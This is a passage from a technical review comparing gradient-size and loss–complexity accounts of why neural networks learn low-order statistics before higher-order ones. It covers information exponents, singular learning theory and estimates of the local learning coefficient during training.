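A more precise theory covers problems where the useful signal lies along one unknown direction v in d dimensions, like the hidden ±1 variable of Székely and colleagues. Let w be a weight vector of length 1 and α = w·v its overlap with v. In high dimensions, a random w is almost perpendicular to v, and |α| is about 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied cases where the average loss depends on w only through α. Near α = 0 it has the form

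L(α) = L(0) − cαᵏ + …, with c > 0

The information exponent is the power k of the first non-zero term. The slope that pulls w towards v is proportional to αᵏ⁻¹, so it is very small at the start if k is large. The table gives orders of magnitude for d = 1,000, ignoring all constant factors, as well as logarithmic factors for k = 3 and k = 4.

| k | Typical signal along v | αᵏ⁻¹ at the start | Examples online SGD needs |
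|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference in means | 1 | d = 1,000 |
| 2 | Difference in variance | 0.03 | between d log d ≈ 7,000 and d log² d ≈ 48,000 |
| 3 | Third cumulant | 0.001 | d² = 1 million |
| 4 | Fourth cumulant | 0.00003 | d³ = 1 billion |

A rough calculation shows where the general formula, dᵏ⁻¹ for k of 3 or more, comes from. Each step uses one example, whose gradient has a length of about √d and points mostly in irrelevant directions. With a step size of η/d, the step moves w sideways by about η/√d. Rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks α by a fraction of about η²/d. The signal, meanwhile, raises α by about ηαᵏ⁻¹/d. For the signal to win, η must be smaller than about αᵏ⁻². At the largest permitted η, the overlap needs about

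d/(ηαᵏ⁻²) ≈ d/α²⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ = dᵏ⁻¹

steps to grow to a substantial size. A weak signal is therefore slow for two reasons. The pull itself is small, and SGD has to take smaller steps to keep the noise from drowning it.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this count is correct up to logarithmic factors. The overlap stays near zero with far fewer examples, but w converges to v with slightly more. They proved that once the overlap is substantial, the remaining descent takes only on the order of d examples. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the search takes about a billion steps and the descent takes thousands, so a plot of the loss would look flat for almost the entire run and then drop suddenly.

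The exponent depends on the loss and the neuron's response curve as well as the data. A difference in variance gives k = 2 only if the curve has a suitable quadratic part. Ben Arous and colleagues found that minor changes to the curve can greatly change the number of examples needed. Their theorems assume that the average loss falls steadily as the overlap rises from 0 to 1 and the noise in the gradient stays within certain bounds.

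### Correlated latent variables

Neural networks can learn from photographs, which would hardly be possible if every higher-order signal took d³ examples. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) looked for an explanation. They built a two-class task from the kind of data that Bardone and colleagues later used for their one-neuron denoiser. One class is Gaussian noise. The other has a different mean and the two special directions, u (extra variance) and v (a hidden ±1 variable). They trained a two-layer network with 128 inputs and 512 hidden neurons on this task.

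The network learned the mean first, then the covariance, then the higher cumulants, with long plateaus in between. It began to use the higher cumulants only after more than a million steps, which is in line with d³ ≈ 2.1 million. But when the same network was trained on CIFAR-10, its loss fell smoothly, without plateaus.

Linking the synthetic task's two hidden variables removed the plateaus. In the first version, the Gaussian variable λ along u and the ±1 variable ν along v were independent. In the second, ν was the sign of λ, and the network began to use the higher cumulants after about 10,000 steps.

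The expansion of the loss explains the change. For a single neuron with overlaps α_u and α_v, and with the difference in means left out, it begins

L = L₀ − pα_u² − qα_uα_v − rα_v⁴

where q is zero if λ and ν are independent and positive if they are positively correlated. The pull towards v is then qα_u + 4rα_v³. At the start, with d = 1,000, α_u is about 0.03 and α_v³ about 0.00003, so unless q is very small, the correlation strengthens the pull by a factor of hundreds or thousands. As with the denoiser, Bardone and Goldt proved that about d log² d examples are then enough to find both directions if the two overlaps start with the same sign, which happens in half of all random starts. In the other half the correlation pushes both overlaps towards zero. A wide network should avoid this problem because some of its neurons start with the right signs, and their simulations showed no sign of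 it. Tilting u towards v while keeping λ and ν independent does not produce the speed-up.

Correlating λ with ν adds a cross term between u and v to the covariance, so a learner could find v from the covariance alone. To check whether the network also used higher-order statistics, Bardone and Goldt tested it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the original data. Its losses on the two datasets matched for about 10,000 steps and then separated, so the network had begun to use information beyond the mean and covariance. The covariance apparently turns some neurons partly towards v, and from there the higher-order signal is strong enough for them to follow. On this view, the network learns low-order statistics first, and this helps it learn the higher-order ones sooner.

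### Amplitudes and phases

Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (its position). If shifting the images leaves their statistics unchanged, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. This condition roughly holds for small patches of texture. Ricci and colleagues use this to separate the two kinds of information without building Gaussian copies. As an illustration, they combine the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph, and the result looks like a noisy picture of the bird.

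They trained a two-layer network with 30 hidden neurons to tell greyscale patches of cotton from patches of lace, each 16 by 16 pixels. During training they also tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. When the network first began to improve, it did about equally well on the swapped and the original patches, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the originals, because it had begun to use the phases too. This demonstrates the ordering directly, though only for one pair of textures.

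To find out how hard phases are to learn by themselves, Ricci and colleagues constructed a task in which the two classes have identical means and covariances. One class is Gaussian. In the other, they altered the phase φ of a single wave to

φ + ε sin φ + U

where ε sets the strength of the change and U is a random quarter-turn: 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The random turns keep the covariance unchanged. They do not erase the signal at fourth order, because four copies of any quarter-turn add up to whole turns.

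This task has an information exponent of 4 when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The team proved that a single neuron trained by online SGD learns nothing about the altered wave from far fewer than d³ examples, but finds it with somewhat more than d³ log² d. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, d is 256 and d³ is about 17 million. In simulations with d = 100, the neuron failed with on the order of d or d² examples and succeeded with on the order of d³.

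The cotton-and-lace network showed no such gap between learning amplitudes and learning phases. Natural images differ from the theorem's inputs in that their variance is concentrated in slow waves, with amplitudes that fall roughly in proportion to 1/frequency. The team tested whether this matters by training networks on three versions of the textures:

- the original patches, in which both amplitudes and phases differ between the classes;
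- patches with every amplitude set to 1, in which only the phases differ and all waves are equally strong;
- patches in which the lace images have the amplitudes of cotton images, so that only the phases differ but the slow waves remain strong.

Setting the amplitudes to 1 delayed learning considerably. With shared natural amplitudes, the network learned much sooner, even though these amplitudes carried no information about the class. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, and on CIFAR-100 with both SGD and Adam. The three ImageNet versions were normalised to the same overall mean and standard deviation, so the effect comes from how the variance is distributed among the waves.

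In the loss expansion for such inputs, the fourth-order term is proportional to Λ²α⁴, where Λ is the variance of the altered wave. With d = 1,000 and Λ around 1, this is about one millionth at the start. If Λ is around √d, Λ² is about 1,000 and the term rises to about one thousandth, the size of an ordinary second-order signal. From this, Ricci and colleagues conjecture that SGD should need only slightly more than d examples. They did not calculate the random fluctuations that a proof would require, and they replace the smooth fall in amplitudes with a few very strong waves among many equal ones.

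In their simulation of this case, with d = 300 and six strong waves, the neuron unexpectedly turned towards all the strong waves first, including five that were the same in both classes. It later dropped those five and settled on the altered one. It had turned towards the strong waves by about 100,000 steps, but the loss did not begin to fall until after a million. The weights can therefore turn towards high-variance directions before doing so helps with the task, as we would expect if the order of learning depends on the size of the gradient and not on the eventual benefit to the task.

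These results make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because the number of examples needed to learn a fourth-order signal might range from about d log² d to more than d³, depending on how the hidden variables are correlated and how the variance is distributed. A stronger test would be to estimate these properties from a set of photographs in advance, then predict the step at which a network starts to use higher-order statistics.

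### Small models and repeated data

Almost all of these theorems concern a single neuron near its random starting point. Once the overlap is no longer small, every term in the expansion matters, not just the first. The main reply is that larger networks respond to changes in the data as the theory predicts. Correlating the hidden variables speeds up learning in a two-layer network, and flattening the amplitudes slows it down in a ResNet18. Rende and colleagues and Varre and colleagues found a similar mechanism in simplified transformers, where the weights needed for longer patterns receive almost no gradient until other weights have moved. These results are good evidence for the direction of the effects, but not evidence that a quantity like d³ applies to a deep network.

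The d³ figure also depends on SGD using each example only once. Suppose x is Gaussian and the target is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the component of x along v. The average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, and y is also uncorrelated with z², so k = 3 and online SGD needs about d² examples. But the average of y³z is 324, so a learner that could use the cube of the label would have a first-order signal.

Reusing an example gives SGD access to such powers. The first step on the example moves the weights by an amount that depends on its label, so the gradient of a second step on the same example contains the label squared. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes this as equivalent to transforming the labels. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) finds that with repetition this third-order target needs only on the order of d examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the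 information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed is nearly linear in d for polynomial targets in general, using a special reuse schedule that trains one layer at a time. It leaves open whether ordinary repeated passes are as efficient. When examples are reused, the relevant quantity is the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), it is never larger than the information exponent of the original label and can be much smaller.

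Repetition could therefore shrink or remove some of the delays that the one-pass theory predicts. It should matter less for the two-class tasks in this section, because if the label is +1 or −1, its square is always 1 and its cube is the label itself, so its powers add no information. Bardone and Goldt leave open how repetition affects their task. In the experiment with copies of CIFAR-10, real photographs gave the network an advantage before it had seen any of them twice.

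### Scaling, optimisers and noise

The size of a gradient depends on the units of the inputs. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and its fourth moment by 10,000. A strongly amplified fourth-order signal can therefore compete with a covariance signal in a weaker direction, and the experiments of Ricci and colleagues are a mild example of this. So the account predicts an order only for inputs with a given scaling, not that covariances always come before fourth cumulants. Rescaling the inputs might therefore be a way to test the account against its rival.

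Refinetti and colleagues note that plain SGD depends on the choice of coordinates in this way, and that natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for the geometry of the model, would remedy this. Adam makes a cruder correction by dividing each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The U-net of Bardone and colleagues still learned the covariance first under Adam, and the classifiers of Belrose and colleagues passed through the same stages under AdamW. If only raw gradient size mattered, Adam might have been expected to weaken or abolish this ordering. A likely reason the ordering persisted is that each weight's gradient is a single number that sums the signals of every order. Rescaling that number can change the balance between weights, but it leaves the proportions between the orders within each weight's gradient unchanged.

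Another objection is that raw gradient size is the wrong quantity even for SGD. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes every gradient 1,000 times larger, but this has the same effect as raising the learning rate, and it increases the noise as much as the signal. In the calculation behind dᵏ⁻¹, the outcome depends on whether the pull towards v exceeds the random movement in other directions. "Larger gradient" should therefore mean larger relative to the noise from one example to the next.

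Noise doesn't fully explain the order, because the order persists without it. Suppose w follows the average gradient exactly. With suitable units of time, the overlap obeys dα/dt = α for k = 2 and dα/dt = α³ for k = 4. Starting from α = 1/√d with d = 1,000, the second-order signal takes ½ ln d ≈ 3.5 units of time to reach an overlap near 1, and the fourth-order signal takes about d/2 = 500, which is about 140 times as long. With one example per step, the ratio is at least 20,000, according to the counts in the table.

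## The account from a tradeoff between loss and complexity

The loss–complexity account starts from Bayesian inference rather than the steps of SGD. In Bayesian inference, a complex solution has to fit the data better than a simple one to receive the same weight, and the improvement it needs per sample shrinks as the dataset grows. Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, proved the theorem behind this tradeoff. Murfet, Hoogland, Carroll and colleagues argue that neural networks follow a similar pattern during training.

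### Prior, posterior and free energy

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a distribution φ(w) over parameter settings w that expresses how plausible each one is before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the data produces the posterior, up to a constant. If the loss Lₙ is the average of −log p over n samples, the probability of all the samples together is exp(−nLₙ(w)), so

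posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w)

The mean squared error also fits this form if we assume Gaussian noise around the network's output.

To compare whole solutions, we add up this weight over a region U of parameter settings:

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U

The free energy of a region U is F(U) = −log Z(U), so a region with lower free energy has more posterior weight. Because of the logarithm, a region whose free energy is lower by 5 has about 150 times the weight.

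A coin shows how this calculation penalises complexity. Suppose it is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible. We give the two hypotheses equal prior weight, then toss the coin ten times and get six heads. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1,024. Averaged over all possible biases, the probability is only 1/2,310. A bias of 0.6 fits better than a fair coin, but the average also includes biases such as 0.1, which fit badly. After 200 tosses with 120 heads, the proportion of heads is the same, but the unknown bias is about five times as probable as the fair coin.

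### The local learning coefficient

The penalty depends on how many nearby parameter settings fit almost as well as the best one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this into a measure of complexity for a single solution. Take a local minimum w* of the average loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

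V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number m, the multiplicity, is 1 in the simplest cases, and then halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying the parameters to within half the tolerance therefore takes λ more bits.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two two-parameter losses. For L = w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, they spread out along both axes and their area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first area 10,000-fold but the second only tenfold. The second solution is simpler because its parameters need less precision.

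In a regular statistical model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a minimum. Each parameter contributes ½ to the LLC, so the LLC is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are not regular, because many changes to their parameters leave the function they compute unchanged. Their LLC can be far below half the parameter count and can differ between solutions of the same network.

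The local learning coefficient (LLC) also depends on the data. For example, the model f(x) = a²x has one parameter, a. If the true slope is 1, the loss near a = 1 is approximately proportional to (a − 1)², and the LLC is ½. If the true slope is 0, the loss is proportional to a⁴, and the LLC is ¼. The first-layer weights in Rende and colleagues' simplified transformer similarly enter the model through a square.

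*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the LLC exactly for some solutions of a small network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input has a two-dimensional weight vector and a bias, which makes 18 parameters. In one solution, the six vectors point to the corners of a regular hexagon. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, so only 17 directions in parameter space affect it, and the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5. In another solution, five vectors form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The sixth vector and its bias can then vary without affecting the loss, which removes three more directions and lowers the LLC to 14/2 = 7. The pentagon is simpler, but its loss is higher (0.069 against 0.048).

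Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the minimum leaves the LLC the same, whereas the size of a gradient depends on the units of the parameters. Researchers must still choose how large a neighbourhood to consider. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the coefficient of an area is the smallest of the coefficients at its points, so if a large neighbourhood includes a simpler solution than the intended one, the simpler solution sets the coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the local version is still useful because Watanabe's original coefficient concerned the global minimum, which researchers can rarely find.

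### Watanabe's formula

The volume V(ε) leads to an approximation for the free energy. Near w*, the weight of the region is

Z ≈ exp(−nL(w*)) × ∫ exp(−n[L(w) − L(w*)]) φ(w) dw

The exponential inside the integral is close to 1 where the extra loss is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where it is well above 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

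F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

This is only a sketch. Watanabe's proof uses algebraic geometry and assumes some technical conditions. The exact statement uses the loss on the n samples, but the average loss is enough for the comparisons here.

The first two terms, n times the loss and the LLC times log n, usually matter most for large n. The number of bits needed to describe a solution's errors grows in proportion to the data, while the precision needed in its parameters grows much more slowly. Increasing n from 100 to one million multiplies the loss term by 10,000 but the complexity term by only three. The compression argument of Marty and colleagues rests on a similar balance between the number of bits needed to describe a model and the number needed to describe its errors.

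### When the posterior switches

Let u be a simple solution and v a complex one with lower loss. Write ΔL = L(u) − L(v) for the loss that v saves, and Δλ = λ(v) − λ(u) for its extra complexity. Keeping only the two main terms,

F(u) − F(v) ≈ nΔL − Δλ log n

The simple solution has lower free energy as long as this difference is negative. The posterior switches to the complex one when

n / log n > Δλ / ΔL

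When n is at least three, n / log n rises with n, so the posterior does not switch back. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for agents that learn from rewards, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss.

### Frequency tables

Suppose a language has 100 tokens, and we compare tables that predict the next token from zero, one or two previous tokens. A unigram table has 99 free parameters, because the hundredth probability follows from the rest. A bigram table has 99 for each of 100 possible previous tokens, and a trigram table has 99 for each of 10,000 pairs. These are regular models if all the probabilities are positive, so their LLC is half the number of free parameters. Let each step up save 0.5 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the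 logarithm is natural.) If each sample is a randomly drawn run of three tokens with the last one to be predicted, the switching condition gives:

| Table | Free parameters | LLC | Loss per token | Favoured from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | the start |
| Unigram | 99 | 49.5 | 4.1 | 640 samples |
| Bigram | 9,900 | 4,950 | 3.6 | 114,000 samples |
| Trigram | 990,000 | 495,000 | 3.1 | 16 million samples |

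For the step from unigrams to bigrams, Δλ / ΔL = 4,900.5 / 0.5 = 9,801, and n / log n reaches this value when n is about 114,000. The switch to the bigram table is abrupt, since around that point ten more samples multiply the odds in its favour by almost 100.

The order also depends on how much each additional token of context reduces the loss. If knowing one previous token reduced it by less than 0.005 nats, and knowing a second reduced it by a further 0.5, the posterior would move from unigrams to trigrams without ever favouring the bigram table. The account therefore explains why low-order statistics usually come first, but does not imply that they must.

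This example illustrates the formula and is not a model of a transformer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of Pythia's, a bigram table would have 2.5 billion free parameters. The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained had less than a tenth as many, yet they went through a bigram phase. They must have represented the common pairs much more compactly than a table does, so we cannot infer their LLC from the number of n-grams.

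The switches also depend on treating the tables as separate alternatives with equal prior weight. A trigram table can reproduce any bigram table if its probabilities don't depend on the earlier of its two context tokens, but it still has an LLC of 495,000 at its minimum, and it has no other local minimum where the posterior could concentrate first. For a network to show similar switches, its single parameter space must contain regions that behave like tables of different sizes. A singular model can contain such regions because its LLC varies from solution to solution.

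### One principle for several orderings

In principle, the condition covers all the orderings by statistics, because it isn't specific to tokens, pixels or moments. Suppose a model of 32-by-32 colour images had one free parameter for each moment. The second and third orders would then each add over 1,000 times as much complexity as the order before, so each would come later unless it also reduced the loss by over 1,000 times as much. A network may need far fewer parameters than this, for example if the useful part of a higher-order statistic lies along a single direction.

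*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) connects the two ideas more directly for text. Like Belrose and colleagues, Chen and Murfet use the fact that moments of one-hot tokens are joint frequencies. They then split the table of these frequencies into patterns of decreasing strength, where rarer bigrams are weaker patterns.

This suggests how the account could explain a network learning a frequent trigram before a rare bigram. Suppose that learning an n-gram uses one free parameter, with an LLC of ½, and reduces the loss by 1 nat each time the n-gram occurs. The posterior will include a trigram that occurs once in 10,000 tokens after about 55,000 tokens, and a bigram that occurs once in ten million after about 92 million. The trigram comes first because it reduces the loss per token by more while adding the same complexity. On this account, frequency matters,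 as Biderman and colleagues say, but so does the complexity of representing a pattern. Real n-grams share parameters, so the complexities they add will not be equal or simply sum.

The account also covers the later stages of training, unlike most theorems behind the gradient account. Watanabe's formula compares any two local minima, however late in training a network reaches them, if the technical conditions hold. Each later solution should have lower loss and a higher LLC than the one it replaces, but the next stage need not involve higher-order statistics.

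Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the condition to explain one such case. They gave a transformer sequences of example inputs and outputs from a noisy linear function, and trained it to predict each output. The function in each sequence came from a fixed set of M functions. The transformer could use ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line or plane that works for any linear function. Or it could memorise the M functions and work out which one had produced the examples. Memorising gives lower loss on the training data, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, while its complexity should rise. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected three kinds of training run:

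- with few functions, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so the transformer should head straight for it;
- with an intermediate number, the transformer should approach ridge regression first and memorise later;
- with many, memorising saves too little loss to justify its complexity by the end of training, so the transformer should stay with ridge regression.

All three occurred. For values of M between 16 and 128, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the memorising solution. From M = 362 upwards, it reached ridge regression and stayed there. Other researchers had already reported the temporary ridge stage, so the tradeoff account explains a known effect more than it predicts a new one. It explains both why the less accurate solution appears and why it later disappears. This requires both sides of the tradeoff, because a preference for simple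 solutions would explain only why that solution appears, and a preference for low loss would explain only why it disappears.

Elliott and colleagues extended Watanabe's theorem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and used it to predict plateaus in regret separated by sudden drops. They trained an agent to find a goal on a grid. The goal was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. In a typical run, the agent first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the goal if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the goal wherever it was. A policy that ignores the goal's position is plausibly simpler than one that uses it.

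### The terms left out

The switching condition drops every term that grows more slowly than log n, but these terms are large in the frequency tables. If all 100 previous tokens are equally common, each row of the bigram table receives only n/100 of the samples, so its complexity term is 49.5 log(n/100), not 49.5 log n. Over 100 rows, the difference is 4,950 log 100, or about 22,800. This constant drops out of the asymptotic formula, but at 114,000 samples it amounts to 40% of the bigram table's complexity term. Including it moves the switch to bigrams from 114,000 samples to about 63,000, and the switch to trigrams from 16 million to about 6 million. The order of the tables stays the same, but the exact sample sizes in the example are not reliable.

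The prior contributes another constant, which depends on how much prior weight lies near each solution. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay a switch or remove it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the lower-order terms of the two solutions cancel, and list this as a limitation of their explanation. The assumption is least safe when n is small, which is when the first stages of learning should take place.

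Researchers can check whether the approximation works, at least in small models. For the network with two hidden units, Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. They then drew parameter settings from the posterior at various sample sizes and found the switch between 600 and 700. Below about 400 samples, they could no longer classify the settings reliably and did not expect the formula to hold. This is good evidence that the formula can work at a realistic sample size, but it comes from a network with only 18 parameters.

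The leading terms also fail to describe grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds a solution that works on new ones. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a move to a simpler solution with equal loss, but the simpler solution should have been favoured all along under the main formula. They suggest that lower-order terms could account for the delay. Relying on those terms makes the account harder to refute unless someone calculates them in advance.

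### From Bayesian inference to SGD

Watanabe's theorem describes a posterior over all parameter settings as the number of samples grows, whereas SGD moves a single setting over time. The account's supporters acknowledge that they have no theorem connecting the two. Carroll and colleagues attribute the similarity to "some as-yet-unknown principle", and Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship an open challenge. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Bayesian process as an analogy when dividing training into stages.

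One difficulty is deciding what should take the place of n. Elliott and colleagues use the total number of samples SGD has processed up to a given step, which is the batch size times the number of steps. This is reasonable if every sample is new. But Chen and colleagues trained their small network on the same 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes, and its loss still fell in stages. The posterior given those examples stays the same however many times the network trains on them, so the stages must have come from training time rather than from an increase in distinct samples.

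SGD also has to move between solutions in small steps, and a barrier of high loss can stop it. The posterior has no such constraint. As n grows, its weight can shift from one region to a distant one, whatever lies between them. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD make the switch from pentagon to hexagon they had found in the posterior. They say it may happen, but with a low probability at each step.

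The account also has a problem late in training. For any finite number of functions M, the formula implies that a transformer will eventually memorise them, because memorising has lower loss. But when M was large, Carroll and colleagues' transformers never moved from ridge regression to memorising. The experiment does not show why. The transformers might have lacked the capacity to memorise so many functions or needed more training, or SGD might differ from Bayesian inference in this respect.

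The formula also requires each solution to be a local minimum of the loss. A language model that has learned only bigrams is probably not at one, since it can still reduce its loss by using longer patterns. Chen and Murfet partly address this by arguing that if we remove from the data the weaker patterns the model has not yet learned, its current parameters may be close to a minimum of the loss on the modified data. They prove, under several assumptions, that sufficiently weak patterns barely affect the usual estimate of the LLC. This makes the estimates easier to interpret, but it does not show that SGD pauses at such points.

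There are still reasons to expect a connection between the posterior and SGD. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same family of polygon solutions accounted for both the regions where the posterior concentrated and the plateaus where SGD slowed down. They argue that the two are related because points where the gradient vanishes shape the paths of systems that follow a gradient, and the geometry around those points also determines the LLC. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a close relative of SGD, adds Gaussian noise to each step and so samples approximately from the posterior. Ordinary SGD has noise from its random batches, but this noise isn't guaranteed to have the right size or shape to sample from the posterior.

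Chen and colleagues therefore propose a limited link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches from the first to the second at some sample size. The posterior can also make switches that SGD never makes, such as the one from pentagon to hexagon, without contradicting the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues' analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the SGD transitions they observed, and was inconclusive for those two. Even if the hypothesis is true, it can't be used to calculate the training step at which a transition will occur.

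## Measurements of complexity during training

If training trades loss against complexity, a network's LLC should rise as the network learns higher-order statistics. Researchers can calculate the LLC exactly only for very small networks, so for larger ones they estimate it at a series of checkpoints.

### Estimating the LLC

A sampler starts at a checkpoint w* and wanders through nearby parameter settings in small, noisy steps. The estimate depends on how far the loss rises on average. If many directions are flat, the sampler easily finds settings that fit as well as the checkpoint, so the rise is small and the solution counts as simple. Hoogland and colleagues use the estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced:

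λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

Here E averages over settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The factor β scales the effective number of samples, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint. To draw the settings, the sampler repeats the step

w ← w − (δ/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance δ

where δ is the step size and L is the loss on a random batch. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the relative of SGD that samples approximately from the posterior.

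Without the pull, if the loss rises as aw² in a single parameter w, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) for any positive a, because the sampler stays closer to the minimum when a is larger. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, the usual contribution of one parameter to the LLC. If the loss rises as w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ) and the contribution is ¼, and if the loss doesn't change with w, the contribution is zero.

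The pull complicates this. A direction in which the loss has curvature h (its second derivative) now contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

so steep directions count almost in full and shallow ones hardly at all. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues report γ = 100 and nβ ≈ 22, which means that a direction with a curvature of 4.6 contributes only half the usual amount. Carroll and colleagues used γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, which moves the halfway point to a curvature of about 0.0003. Estimates from different studies are therefore not on one scale, and only comparisons made with the same settings mean much.

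In theory, nβ should be n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million samples. Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the sampler's batch size of 100, which gives an nβ of about 22, because larger values force the sampler to take very small steps. This makes the measurement coarser. An estimate of 22 then corresponds to an average rise in loss of one nat, whereas the LLC describes the limit in which the permitted rise shrinks to zero.

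The sampler's estimate explodes if the steps are too large, and it hasn't settled by the end of the run if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution, which lowers the estimate. Carroll and colleagues looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed the same. Settings that work at the end of training can still fail at earlier checkpoints.

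Another problem is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one. On a slope, the sampler drifts downhill, which also lowers the estimate. A stronger pull toward the checkpoint limits the drift but causes the estimate to miss more of the shallow directions. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, but they have no theory of why the method works away from local minima. They suggest that it may measure the LLC of a different loss, for which the checkpoint is a stationary point. Chen and Murfet's idea of removing unlearned patterns from the data is a way to construct such a loss.

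### Staircases in a small autoencoder

Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Theirs compresses six inputs into two hidden units. When the loss dropped suddenly, the estimate jumped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The posterior should show the same pattern as the amount of data grows.

Their exact values also show how much complexity this network adds when it learns a mean. In the pentagon solution, the network always outputs zero for the sixth input. In a variant, it always outputs that input's mean, which is 1/12 because the input is non-zero one time in six and then averages ½. Using the mean reduces the loss by (1/12)², or about 0.007. It also raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5, because three parameters can no longer vary freely.

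| Solution | Output for the sixth input | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Always 0 | 7 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | Always its average, 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | Depends on the input | 8.5 | 0.048 |

The hexagon has the same LLC as the variant and a lower loss, so the posterior should not favour the variant at any sample size, according to the main terms of the free energy formula. The loss–complexity account does not predict a stage in which this network uses only the sixth input's mean.

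Rising complexity does not by itself show that a tradeoff drives learning. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linearity, also move in steps from simple solutions to complex ones. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have derived this behavior from the training dynamics, in which the network learns each pattern of correlation at its own rate, strongest first. A network that learned in order of gradient size could produce the same stepwise rise in complexity and fall in loss.

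### Bigrams, n-grams and induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator to a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. The model had attention heads but not the fully connected layers that transformers normally include. It trained on part of the Pile with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

They divided training into stages at plateaus in the LLC, where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. Then they looked for changes in the model's predictions and internal structure that coincided with each stage.

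| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns bigram statistics |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common three- and four-token sequences and starts using token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads complete the induction circuit |
| After 17,000 | No significant change identified |

The evidence for the bigram stage comes from the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the bigram frequencies in its training data. A perfect bigram table would have a cross-entropy equal to the entropy of those frequencies. The model came closest to that value at about step 900, when its cross-entropy was 0.3 nats higher. The model was too small to store the whole table, which has about 25 million free parameters for a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

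A second test supports this reading. A bigram predictor uses only the current token, not its position in the text. When the researchers removed the model's position information, its loss hardly changed at checkpoints before step 900 but clearly increased at later ones.

To measure the next stage, they compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The ratio improved greatly for three-token and four-token sequences between steps 900 and 6,500. Because the vocabulary is small, most of the improved sequences they give as examples are pieces of single words, such as "L", "in" and "ux". The LLC does not plateau between the learning of three-token and four-token sequences, so this experiment separates bigrams from longer patterns but does not show which of the longer patterns is learned first.

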